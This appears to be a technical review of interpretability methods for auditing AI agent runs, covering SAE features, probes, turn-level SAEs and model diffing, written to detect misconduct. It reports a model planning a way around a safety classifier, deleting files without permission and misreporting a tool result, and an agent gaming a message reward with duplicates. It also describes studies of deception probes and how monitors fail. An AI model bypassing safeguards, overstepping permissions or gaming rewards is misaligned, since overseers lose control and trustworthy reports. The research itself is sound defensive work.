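The "cheating" feature ranks first on the pairs but is almost useless on the new runs. The language model that the auditor used to write the pairs made the dishonest agent announce that it was going to cheat, which the agent in the staged runs rarely did. When the auditor inserts the words "cheat" and "fake" into harmless turns, the feature becomes just as active. The "editing test files" feature fires on the misconduct, but also whenever an agent updates a test for a good reason.

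The feature with the lowest rank on the pairs is the best candidate. At the same threshold, it would flag about 4 of the 10 bad runs in the collection, along with about 100 good ones. With only 50 staged runs, the 95% interval for its recall is about 28% to 54%. Real misconduct may also look different from the staged kind. If the auditor had used these runs to choose among hundreds of features, the chosen feature's result would be too optimistic, and the auditor would need another set of runs to measure it fairly.

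### Features that react only to words

Ma and colleagues tested how often this kind of failure occurs. They looked for features of reasoning by comparing worked solutions with ordinary web text, and selected the top 100 features by Cohen's $d$ in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Then they inserted a few of each feature's most activating words, sometimes with the words that usually came before them, into text without reasoning. Counting small effects, between 45% and 90% of the features became measurably more active. In the 14 combinations covered by the main results, 23% to 66% showed a large effect.

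Gemini 3 Pro examined 248 of the remaining features. For each one, it proposed what the feature might detect and tried to show that the feature wasn't detecting reasoning. It wrote texts that contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning texts to keep their meaning but stop the feature from activating. None of the 248 features passed these tests. Many detected phrases such as "Let's break down" or the formal style of textbooks.

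Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose the activation for a behaviour has two parts. One is a cue of strength $a$ that lies along a single direction, such as a word that appears in most examples. The other has an overall size of $b$ and is spread over $m$ directions, because the same behaviour can take many forms. In an ideal dictionary that contains all these directions, a sparsity penalty of strength $\lambda$ subtracts $\lambda/2$ from the size of every value and sets anything smaller to zero. The expected squared size of what is left of the varied part is at most

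$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

If $a = b = 2$, $m = 100$ and $\lambda = 1$, the penalty reduces the cue from 2 to 1.5, so 56% of its squared size remains. A typical value in each of the other 100 directions is 0.2, and the cutoff of 0.5 is $u = 2.5$ times that, so at most 1.4% of the varied part remains. This simplified model doesn't describe how real SAEs learn, but it explains why a sparse dictionary could keep the word "wait" and lose the reasoning around it.

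The experiments concern features for reasoning, and features for deception might do better. The standard is also stricter than an audit needs, since a determined search would probably find counterexamples to most useful detectors. A candidate feature only has to be active in bad runs much more often than in good ones. The word test is still worth running because it is quick and removes features like the "cheating" one in the invented example.

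Differences other than wording can also distort the ranking. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026) trained an SAE on reasoning texts that had earned high or low rewards, and found a few features that separated the two groups well. But 99% of the high-reward texts had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward texts, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies separated the groups with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.83. The features mostly showed whether the solution was complete. An auditor can train the same kind of classifier on the contrastive pairs before recording any activations. If the classifier separates them easily, the pairs need rewriting.

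### How Anthropic chose features for two Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes an automated pipeline that builds contrastive pairs for a list of concepts, including deception, distress and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that someone is testing it), and uses them to identify SAE features. Anthropic trained the SAE on one snapshot of the model, about two thirds of the way through its layers, and checked that the reconstruction error and the number of active features stayed stable on other snapshots. Anyone who applies an old SAE to a newer version of an agent needs this check, although stable error doesn't guarantee that every feature has kept its meaning.

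For the same model, Anthropic also used a few contrastive prompts to build directions for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations. One pair contrasted an AI undergoing testing with an AI having a conversation, and another contrasted a fictional scenario with a real one. Suppressing the direction from the first pair moderately increased misbehaviour in simulated audits and made the model mention testing less often. The other evaluation-awareness directions had much smaller effects. Sensible prompt pairs for the same concept can therefore give quite different directions, so an auditor should try more than one pair.

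Anthropic compared these directions with controls built from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. A scan can use the same control. If features chosen from irrelevant pairs do as well on the held-out runs as the real candidates, there is no evidence that the candidates track the behaviour.

Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the same kind of pipeline, with a list of behaviours that also included reward hacking and unsafe behaviour. Anthropic added features that its researchers had noticed while studying individual transcripts, which can cover behaviour that nobody thought to list. It then used the features to flag transcripts from training for filtering and review.

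Some of the cases suggest that the features respond to more than words. In one, a safety classifier had blocked Mythos Preview from putting a dangerous permissions flag in a script, and the model planned a way around the block. Features for secrecy, evasion and policy violations became active, although the text mentioned none of these. But descriptions from an activation verbalizer suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. The features seem to have become active because the model was getting around a check, which makes them useful for finding the segment but doesn't show whether the model meant to do wrong.

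A similar caution comes from Opus 4.6, whose deception features became active when it reported that a tool had returned 491, although the tool had returned 492. Closer study indicated that the model had computed the correct answer earlier and repeated it, with no sign of a plan to deceive. The features fired after the model had written the number, apparently because it then detected that its report was false.

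Anthropic selected these cases because they were informative, and its descriptions of the two pipelines don't give the recall of the chosen features, so we can't tell how many relevant events they miss. Anthropic does report that one class of evaluation-awareness features fired for a relevant reason in about 1 in 1,000 Opus 4.6 training transcripts, which shows that the method can find rare events.

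### Features, probes, and persona and emotion vectors

Once an SAE exists, an auditor can look for a new concept with a modest set of pairs, but every new probe needs its own training examples. Persona and emotion vectors are directions that researchers compute from generated texts. For a persona vector, they prompt a model to act with different personalities and compare the activations. For an emotion vector, they use stories about characters who feel the emotion. The prompt determines each text's label, so nobody has to label the texts by hand.

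In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared raw activations with SAE features from Gemma-2-27B as probe inputs. They trained each probe on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested it on four other kinds of lie. The table gives AUROC for a linear probe, where 0.5 is chance. The last column gives scores for probes trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half. Those probes used activations from a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive, so their scores show roughly what was possible but are not a matched comparison.

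| Kind of lie in the test | Raw activations | SAE features | Trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity or trait | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of a user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous task | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The SAE made little difference. The SAE probe could combine all 131,072 features, so the result doesn't show that a single selected feature would do as well as a probe on raw activations. An auditor who has good labelled examples will usually lose little by using a probe. The main advantages of SAE features are that people can inspect them and use them when labelled examples are scarce.

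Changing the kind of lie mattered far more. Both probes did worse than chance on the last kind, tending to score honest answers higher than lies. In another model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, a linear probe's AUROC on these lies was only 0.13. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a plain fabrication and a denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways, although the artificial training data probably contributed. An auditor who closely studied only the highest-scoring answers would miss most of these lies.

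Training a probe on all three types of lie together was not the best choice for any test set, so a separate probe for each kind of deception may be safer than one for deception in general. The study did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

Changing the topic seems to reduce a probe's accuracy less than changing the behaviour. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that probes on Qwen-3-14B judged 88.2% of answers correctly on topics included in training and 81.0% on topics left out. A method that trained the model to report honestly on its own answers reached 90.6% on the new topics, but a probe needs only the model's activations and no retraining.

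Detectors may also fail in new settings for a theoretical reason. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) considers a model with more concepts than dimensions, in which different combinations of concepts can produce the same activation. If the training examples contain concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, a linear probe can do well on both combinations and still fail when concepts 1 and 3 occur together. SAEs also failed to recover the underlying concepts in this setting. By analogy, a detector built from pairs about lying in conversation and honest work in a terminal may fail on an agent that lies in a terminal.

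The evidence for persona and emotion vectors is thinner. Anthropic found that vectors for positive emotions became more active shortly before Mythos Preview did something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and steering towards them made these actions more likely. Steering towards negative emotions or a careful, systematic personality made them less likely. An auditor guessing in advance would probably have scanned for anger or fear instead of positive emotions. These results concern causes, though, and don't measure how many destructive runs an auditor would catch with the vectors. Moustafa and colleagues tested a direction for lies made in a similar way, by subtracting the average activation of truthful answers from that of deceptive ones. On raw activations from Gemma, its AUROC was between 0.37 and 0.53 on the four kinds of lie, which is no better than chance.

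The auditor should compare any type of candidate with a classifier that doesn't use the agent's activations. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a small network trained on records of agent runs, with a linear probe on top. It detected reward hacking with an AUC of 0.947 and caught 83% of cases at a 5% false-alarm rate. A language-model judge had almost the same AUC but caught 71%. The test cases came from the same dataset as the training runs, so the classifier may do less well on new data. Even so, a feature for reward hacking has to find cases that such a classifier misses to justify replaying the runs.

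### How reliable the labels are

The auditor also needs to know what a selected feature represents, and most people rely on automated labels for this. Delphi, a widely used library from the research group EleutherAI, has a language model write each label from example texts. It then scores the label by having a model use it to predict which sentences activate the feature (detection) and whether highlighted tokens do (fuzzing).

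Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B and judged 19 (38%) inadequate. Seven of these labels didn't match when the feature was active, often because they were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the input, although the feature had more to do with what the model was about to write. Two were false and three were hard to understand. One feature that responded to words about television had a label about the preposition "on".

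Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent that could write test sentences, steer the model and revise its label. They also asked interpretability researchers to label the same features with similar tools. The scores are averages over 27 features, and the overall average includes a third measure based on text similarity.

| Who wrote the labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Overall average | Features with the best label |
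|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Labelling agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The low human scores probably reflect the scoring method more than the experts' ability. For one feature, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the human label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. The experts tried to account for the weaker activations, which are much noisier and make up more than 98% of all activations, and the scoring model had trouble applying their longer descriptions. The agent learned to write labels like Delphi's because those scored well. Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that many features have no short, accurate description, but call their evidence for this weak. A short label may still be good enough to explain a flag from a scan with a high threshold, because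 such a scan uses only the strongest activations.

Features labelled as deception also failed a more direct test in *The Secret Agenda* (2025), where Llama 3.3 70B played a game and lied about which faction it belonged to. Turning these features up or down did not stop the lies. The labels may have been wrong, or the features may detect deception without causing it. In the second case they could still be useful for scanning, but only a test on held-out lies would show whether they are.

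Marin-Llobet and Ferrando try to make the labels more trustworthy with a system that tests them. One agent takes groups of prompts and finds features that are more active in one group than in the others. A second agent proposes a label for a feature, then writes 12 prompts that should activate it and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It runs the prompts through the model, looks at where the label failed and revises it, up to four times. When two labels fit about equally well, the system reports both.

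One of the revised labels ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Four revised labels competed with one original, so a revised label would rank first 80% of the time if all five were equally good. Only the Claude 4 Sonnet figure is higher than that. The tests are also noisy. For one feature, two labels about informal French in discussions of technology were nearly identical, but prompts written to match the first activated the feature strongly and prompts written to match the second activated it less than the controls did.

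The evidence for the feature search is stronger. The features it found for programming, mathematics and harmful content were clearly more active on matching prompts than on random ones. In a case study, the system found a direction for hazardous content involving explosives. Suppressing it weakened the model's refusal of a dangerous request without affecting its refusal of an unrelated one. But these features mostly distinguish topics. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando say the system's test prompts are generally worse for abstract or context-dependent features, which would include most features for deception.

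Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that testing a feature's label this way costs about 12 cents with GPT-5.4, so testing 100 candidates would cost about $12. For an audit, it would be better to take the test texts from real agent runs, including runs where the agent only reads about the behaviour, than to have a model write them all.

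## Finding features that nobody listed in advance

Contrastive pairs can only find features for behaviour that the auditor has thought of. An agent may also do something nobody listed, as when the Diplomacy agent that Yan and colleagues studied began to write the same diary entry more than once. An auditor can look for such behaviour without guessing it in advance by comparing runs that differ in a recorded variable, such as training step, model version or task success, and checking which features differ with it. But testing every feature in a dictionary turns up many differences by chance, and many of the real differences have nothing to do with misconduct.

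### Scoring every feature against a known variable

The comparison starts by reducing each feature's activity in a run to one number. Yan and colleagues did this in four ways: a yes-or-no score for whether the feature was active at all, its highest value, its mean and its sum. Suppose a feature reaches 9 on one token of run A and 0.5 on 100 tokens of run B. Run A has the higher maximum, run B has the higher sum (50 against 9), and the yes-or-no score is the same for both. The yes-or-no score is nearly useless for common features in long runs, because they are almost always active somewhere in 200,000 tokens. The sum grows with the length of the run, so a feature can appear to increase during training just because the agent writes more.

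The auditor then measures how closely these numbers follow the variable. Spearman correlation ranks the runs by the feature's score and again by the variable. If there are no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of run $j$ and $n$ is the number of runs. If runs from five successive training steps score 1, 3, 2, 5 and 40, their ranks are 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5, and $\rho$ is 0.9. The extreme value of 40 counts no more than a 6 would. Yan and colleagues also used isotonic regression, which fits a curve that can only go in one direction. Four ways of summarising a run and two measures of correlation gave eight scores per feature, and they used all eight.

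Scoring features one at a time can mislead when something else affects both the feature and the variable being predicted. Hard tasks produce more error messages and more failures, for example, so a feature for error messages will predict failure even if it is unrelated to the agent's conduct. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses this by extending a method from Movva and colleagues. In the original method, an SAE turns each text into a list of feature values, and a regression picks the features that best predict the variable. A language model then compares texts in which a chosen feature is strong with texts in which it is zero, and writes a hypothesis about the difference. In the extended version, the regression also accounts for other known facts, which for agent runs could include length and task type. *Position*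 (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, reports that the original method produced better hypotheses than prompting a language model or counting phrases.

### Separating real differences from chance

In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, Carlson (2025) gives an example with 10,000 features, of which 100 really differ between two groups of texts. A test at the 5% level might find all 100, but it would also flag about 495 of the other 9,900, so 83% of its findings would be false. The dictionary in the Diplomacy study had 26 times as many features. The same test would flag about 13,000 of them by chance, and more if the researcher tried eight scores for each feature and kept the best.

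The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 262,144 features, a result then has to be so strong that chance would produce it less than once in five million tests. This keeps the probability of even one false finding below 5%, but it discards many real differences that are weaker. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction tolerates some false findings. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $i$ for which

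$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

and keeps the first $i$ features. With $q = 0.1$, no more than 10% of the kept features are false on average.

That guarantee holds if the tests are independent or depend on one another in certain known ways. SAE features overlap, since several can activate on the same phrase, and Carlson considers their dependence too complicated to meet this condition. Carlson's procedure limits the probability of $k$ or more false findings, where the researcher picks a small $k$, such as 5, in advance. To set the threshold, it multiplies each text's deviations from the average by a random number and recomputes the test results for all features. Using the same number for all of a text's features preserves the overlap between them. The procedure repeats this many times and sets the threshold at the level that the $k$-th largest result exceeds in only 5% of repetitions.

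*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compares real features with artificial ones called knockoffs. Each knockoff imitates a real feature's relations with the other features but has no link to the variable being studied, so the method selects a real feature only if its link to the variable is clearly stronger than its knockoff's. In Pythia-70M, a small model, the method selected 129 of 512 very active features as relevant to whether a text was positive or negative, with a target of 10% false findings. It approximates the distribution of feature values with a bell curve, which fits most SAE features poorly because they are zero on most tokens.

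An auditor can check any of these procedures with a placebo test, which Carlson also recommends for choosing $k$. The auditor assigns the runs to groups at random and repeats the whole analysis, including any choice among several scores. Any feature that passes is then a false finding, and the number of these is roughly how many false findings to expect in the real comparison.

None of this helps if the runs are less independent than the test assumes. In the Diplomacy data, all runs in a batch came from the same version of the model, and each set of 16 runs shared a random seed for the other players. There were only 25 batches, so a feature that drifted for any reason could correlate strongly with the training step. The 900 runs would make that correlation look more certain than it was. Only repeating the training could show whether the change would happen again. About 60% of the features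 were positively correlated with the step, which suggests a common cause such as longer outputs. Yan and colleagues report no correction for the number of features they tested, and relied instead on later tests of the hypotheses.

A strict correction also makes rare misconduct hard to find. Suppose that half of the 10,000 invented runs succeeded, including all ten bad runs, and that one feature was active only in those ten. Ten randomly chosen runs would all be successes about once in 1,000 tries. With a dictionary of 32,768 features, the Bonferroni correction requires odds of about one in 650,000, so even this perfect feature would fail. It would pass if there were 20 such runs. It would also pass if all ten came from a new model version that produced only 500 of the runs, because the odds of that happening by chance are about one in 10 trillion. The method therefore works best when the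 auditor can find a variable that separates out a small group of runs where the misconduct is concentrated.

### The Diplomacy study

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model from Alibaba, to play Diplomacy using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. They did two training runs, only one of which improved the agent. Each had 25 batches of 128 games, for a total of 6,400 agent runs across both. The agent received 1 point for each supply centre it gained (players win by holding these centres) and 0.02 points for each message it sent in the phases when units move.

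Gemma, the reader model, processed the games in chunks of 1,024 tokens that started 512 tokens apart, or about 97 chunks for a typical game. After scoring the features against the training step, Yan and colleagues had a language model label the highest-scoring ones and rate from 1 to 5 how much each helped to explain the agent's behaviour. They dropped features rated below 3 and had a language model group the rest by similarity into what they call meta-features. One meta-feature combined four features, for Napoleon, empire, royal titles and similar things, and showed that the agent had learned to write like an emperor. The researchers learned little from most single features, even when the label was correct.

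In the test with pairs of excerpts, 90% of the meta-features helped language models tell early from late training, compared with 45% of single features and 21% of hypotheses from summaries. These differences are too large to be chance, but the choice of excerpts made the test easier. One excerpt in each pair came from passages where the feature was active, and the other was random. If the hint was that references to Napoleon increase, the late excerpt would refer to him and the early one usually wouldn't, so a model that followed the hint would be right even if Napoleon had been just as common in early games. The 90% therefore shows mainly that the models could recognise the behaviour. When Yan and colleagues drew both excerpts at random, the average gain in accuracy for features fell from 8 percentage points to 7, which is some reassurance, but they don't report the share of meta-features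 that passed in that version.

Three developers of the training environment also rated the hypotheses without knowing which method had produced them. They found 90% of the hypotheses from summaries helpful, 85% of those from meta-features and 63% of those from single features. In the excerpt test, 32 volunteers gave 277 responses on 18 hypotheses. The table compares some of their results with those of the language models, though the wording of the hypotheses differed slightly between the two tests.

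| Hypothesis about late training | Source | Change in models' accuracy | Change in people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides the map into "my area" and "your area" | Meta-feature | +42 points | +52 points |
| Writes like an emperor | Meta-feature | +47 points | +35 points |
| Switches to foreign languages | Meta-feature | +34 points | −28 points |
| Moves aggressively against Germany | Summaries | +20 points (not significant) | +41 points |
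| Offers peace while planning to attack | Summaries | +27 points (not significant) | −23 points |

Ten of the 18 hypotheses made people less accurate, including five of the six from summaries. Without a hint, people were right about 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Each hypothesis had at most about 15 responses, so the individual figures are very uncertain. The excerpts explain some of the failures. Several of the pairs for foreign languages contained no foreign text, and the short excerpts again put hypotheses about long plans at a disadvantage. Even so, the experts' approval of a hypothesis was a poor guide to whether it would help anyone judge a passage. An auditor who plans to give reviewers a list of features should first check on known cases that the list improves their decisions.

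The most useful discovery for an auditor was the duplicate diary entries. Because the agent earned points for messages, it had started to send duplicates, and one of the features detected this. While investigating this by hand, Yan and colleagues noticed that the agent was also repeating its diary entries, which earned nothing, and they confirmed both patterns with a keyword search. They think the habit of sending duplicates had spread to a similar action. This behaviour was hard to foresee, since a list of reward hacks would probably not have included an action without a reward, but it took a person reading the games to notice it.

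The features also separated the two training runs before the rewards did. Rewards were about the same until batch 9, but from batch 6 a classifier using 20 features distinguished games from the two runs with an AUC of at least 0.8. Nearly all of the classifier's performance came from one feature, which was active when the agent correctly used the tool that ends a phase of the game. The successful agent learned to use the tool and the other did not. This is only one pair of runs, and the researchers already knew how each had ended. Counting calls to that tool would probably have given the same warning, but someone would first have had to know that the tool mattered.

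Yan and colleagues also put ten of the discovered behaviours into the instructions of an untrained agent playing France. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, or 14%. They report a p-value of 0.006, which matches 20 games per condition, but they describe ten. With ten games per condition, the same averages and spreads give a p-value slightly above 0.05, so the improvement is less certain than reported. They also acknowledge that the study covers one game and few training runs, that they tested the ten behaviours only as a bundle, and that most of the links they found are correlations.

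Adding SAEs from two other layers and from two smaller Gemma models, along with summarised versions of the games, raised the share of meta-features that passed only from 90% to 94%. The test left little room for improvement, so this small gain is weak evidence that one layer is enough.

### Exploring collections of text with a reader model

The Diplomacy study used features from Gemma, while the agent was a Qwen model. The difference at batch 6 was therefore in what the two agents wrote, as Gemma represented it. One advantage of this approach is that Gemma stays the same while the agent trains, so a feature means the same thing at every training step. An SAE for the agent itself might fit later versions of the agent less well.

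Like any reader, Gemma could not detect a plan that the agent did not write down. Gemma also processed the text in chunks of at most 1,024 tokens, so it could not connect a promise with a betrayal several turns later. In the invented collection, a chunk of that size would hold about one turn.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, developed the approach as a general tool for exploring text. They read the texts with Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE of 65,536 features. To compare two collections, they measured the share of texts in which each feature was active and subtracted one share from the other. A language model then turned the features with the largest differences into hypotheses, and another checked these against the texts. When they compared the answers of ten leading models, they found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage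 points more often than the other models. On average, the hypotheses from features described larger differences than those from language models that read the answers directly, and producing them took between an eighth and a half as many tokens.

Jiang and colleagues also searched for features that occur together unexpectedly, which requires no variable to compare against. They scored each pair with normalised pointwise mutual information:

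$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of texts with feature $i$, and $p(i,j)$ is the share with both. The score is 0 if the features are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. To leave out obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", the researchers kept only pairs with dissimilar labels. In a test, they hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. They found the combinations using the features, while a language model's success depended on the order of the texts. In the training data of another model, Tulu-3, they found that answers to some maths questions tended to contain the word "hope". The model had learned to add "I hope it is correct" to its answers, even for some programming questions.

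In an audit, pairs of features that occur together could reveal an odd combination, such as deleting files and describing the work as routine. But 65,536 features form more than two billion pairs, and two features that are each active in only one text get a perfect score if it happens to be the same text. An auditor looking for rare events would have to sort through many coincidental pairs. The choice of SAE matters too. Jiang and colleagues used one with labels for only 61,521 features, possibly because its maker, Goodfire, had removed many of the harmful ones, which an auditor looking for misconduct may need. All their texts were also shorter than 2,048 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about long runs.

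The advantage over language models may depend on how well researchers set up the language models. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared an adapted version of this feature-based method with an improved method that uses only language models. In the improved method, a language model notes how two models' answers to the same prompt differ, software groups similar notes, and a language model summarises each group. On 500 new prompts, the two methods' hypotheses were about equally accurate and applied about equally often. The language-model method described behaviour more generally. For example, it reported that a new version of Gemini used more tables, while the feature-based method picked out vertical bars and hyphens. When one model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68, only the language-model method detected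 the change.

Ranking differences by frequency, as Jiang and colleagues do, can put the worst behaviour low on the list. One model that Kempf and colleagues studied had learned to give risky financial advice. The hypothesis that it gave harmful advice applied to only 3.4% of the prompts, but identified the right model every time it applied. An auditor should therefore also look at differences that are rare but consistent.

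Both methods missed the hidden trait of a model trained to assume that its user was a woman. They found only side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. The model never stated the assumption in its answers to the test prompts, so Kempf and colleagues conclude that no method that looks only at outputs could have found it with those prompts. They suggest that access to the model's activations might have helped.

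### Comparing two versions of a model from the inside

An auditor who has the weights of both versions can compare their activations directly. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for finetuning, which is further training of an existing model. They ran the original and the finetuned model on the same 10,000 texts, which had nothing to do with the finetuning, and subtracted one activation from the other at the middle layer:

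$$\delta = h^{\text{finetuned}} - h^{\text{original}}$$

The researchers averaged this difference over the texts for each of the first five tokens, then interpreted it in two ways. They converted it into the words it made most likely, and they added it to the finetuned model's activations to see what the model wrote. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words were about cooking. With the difference added, the model began to write about cakes when asked for a joke about a physicist.

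As a test of how informative the activation differences were, an agent running on GPT-5 received the results and could also send both models five prompts. It identified the general purpose of the finetuning for 91% of 33 test models, compared with 39% for an agent that could send 50 prompts but had no activation differences. The first agent identified more specific details for 30% of the models, and the second did so for 1%.

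These were easy cases, and Minder and colleagues warn against generalising from them. Each model had trained on one narrow subject, so it could do better on its training data by always favouring that subject. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the general purpose of the training. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The training behind a new release of a commercial agent is more like chat training, so an auditor could conclude little from a clean result. The method is better suited to finding narrow training that someone added at the end. It still worked when the researchers compared the finetuned model with the version from before chat training.

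Other methods compare models in more detail. A crosscoder is a kind of SAE that learns one dictionary for two models, so it can show which features only one of them uses. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends this to models with different architectures. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two versions of a model assign to each next token and finds the tokens whose probabilities change most often. Like Minder and colleagues' method, it can reveal the subject of finetuning from unrelated text. It could also separate two subjects when a model had been trained on both.

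These comparisons show how a model has changed, but they don't identify which of its runs are bad. If a change looks worrying, the auditor can write contrastive pairs for it and test the resulting features on new runs, as they would for a behaviour named in advance.

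## Describing a whole turn with a few features

An ordinary SAE gives about 128 feature values for each token, so a turn of 1,000 tokens has 128,000 of them. Most of an auditor's questions are about the turn as a whole, such as whether the agent was fixing a program or making excuses for a failed test. The turn-averaged SAE that Der and colleagues proposed gives about 128 features for a whole turn, however long it is. It suits properties that last through most of a turn, but it can miss a brief event, such as one line of code that does serious harm.

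### Averaging the activations of a turn

The method starts with the activation $x_t$ of every token $t$ in a turn $T$ and takes their mean:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t$$

The mean has as many numbers as a single activation, so researchers can train an SAE on it without changing the SAE's design or code:

$$z = \mathrm{BatchTopK}\big(W^{enc}(\bar{x} - b^{dec}) + b^{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{dec} z + b^{dec}$$

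Training minimises the squared distance between $\bar{x}$ and $\hat{x}$. BatchTopK keeps only the largest feature values in a batch of turns, an average of 128 per turn, so a complicated turn can have more active features than a simple one.

Averaging changes which features are worth learning. Suppose that in a turn of 1,000 tokens, a direction for Python code has a strength of 2 on 900 tokens, and a direction for the word "the" has a strength of 10 on 40 tokens. Averaged over the turn, the code direction has a strength of 1.8 and the direction for "the" only 0.4. An SAE with a limited number of features therefore reduces its error more by learning the code direction. Der and colleagues compare averaging to a low-pass filter, which keeps the slow changes in a signal and removes the fast ones.

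An existing per-token SAE works poorly on activations averaged over a turn, because an average looks unlike the activation of any one token. Der and colleagues found that their per-token SAE had a reconstruction error of 36% on these averages, compared with 10% for their turn-averaged SAE. The turn-averaged SAE did even worse on single tokens, with an error of 180%, when always outputting zeros would give 100%.

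They trained the SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, at a layer about 70% of the way through the model, using chatbot turns from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the public chat collection that contained the digit puzzle. The training data contained about 1.58 million turns and 266 million tokens, an average of 168 tokens per turn. One pass through the data took about an hour and a half on four H100 GPUs.

In the invented collection, each run has 200 turns, so it yields 25,600 turn-level values at one layer instead of 25.6 million. All 10,000 runs together yield 256 million. At one second per value, a person would need about seven hours to read the values for one run instead of 7,100. But they could read the run's text in about ten hours, so even the short lists are too long to read for every run. The auditor still has to rank turns by a few candidate features or give the lists to a language model.

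Averaging over turns saves little computation. The agent's model still has to process every token before its activations can be averaged. The turn-averaged SAE's encoder then runs once per turn instead of 1,000 times, but the encoder of an SAE of this size adds only 1.7% to the model's computation even when run on every token. An auditor who has stored each turn's mean activation can apply the SAE later without replaying the runs.

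### What the turn-level features add

An auditor can also get a short list from a per-token SAE by pooling. To compare the two approaches, Der and colleagues summed each per-token feature's values over the turn and kept the 128 features with the largest totals. This made both lists the same length, so they could differ only in which features they included.

In the puzzle that a chatbot answered with 95, the per-token list contained features for digit sums and place values, but none for errors. The turn-averaged list contained the feature for wrong answers to digit puzzles and another labelled "Confidently stating incorrect mathematical and numerical facts". The first feature may detect only the type of puzzle. The texts that activated it most were wrong answers to very similar puzzles, including a claim that 99 is the highest number below 100 without a 9. If chatbots usually get such puzzles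 wrong, a feature for the puzzle type would receive the same label. Replacing 95 with the correct answer, 88, would test this, but Der and colleagues report no such test. There is better evidence that the second feature detects errors, since it was also active on a claim that 119 is the largest prime number below 100.

The answer was also a single short sentence, so the error was present in nearly the whole turn. A wrong number in an agent's 1,000-token report would contribute much less to the average.

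Another example was an outline for a blog post about car safety standards. The turn-averaged SAE detected the outline format, the subject of cars and the discussion of regulations. The per-token SAE also detected the format, but its other features for the turn were vague ones for business prose and one for the word "design". Der and colleagues found these examples by browsing 316,000 turns held out from training, and chose them because the contrast was clear. The examples are therefore weak evidence of how often turn-level features do better.

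To measure that, the researchers ran two main tests on 2,000 other turns, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. In the matching test, the judge saw a list of feature labels and had to pick which of ten turns it came from. The other test measured how completely a feature list described a turn, which Der and colleagues call "coverage". Claude first summarised each turn under 24 headings, such as topic, tone, intent and certainty. The judge then compared two feature lists with the summary and chose the more complete one. In a variant, the judge ranked all five lists at once. The nested SAE in the table is a hybrid that learns both kinds of feature.

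| Feature list | Right turn out of ten | Comparisons won for completeness | Average rank among five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 2.03 |
| Per-token, maximum over the turn | 95.0% | 67.0% | 2.47 |
| Per-token, sum over the turn | 87.0% | 60.2% | 2.36 |
| Nested, sum over the turn | 70.6% | 31.5% | 3.36 |
| Nested, maximum over the turn | 57.3% | 3.4% | 4.79 |

Per-token features with maximum pooling did best at matching because they often pick out specific words, and a rare word is enough to identify a text. Turn-averaged features lose those words but give a fuller general description.

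The 87.9% overstates the advantage over ordinary SAEs because it averages results against four opponents, including two nested lists that were easy to beat. Against per-token features with maximum pooling, the turn-averaged list won 79.7% of comparisons. In *Circuits Updates*, Der and colleagues give 77% for turn-averaged against per-token features. The turn-averaged list had a smaller lead in the ranking test, where it came first 44% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

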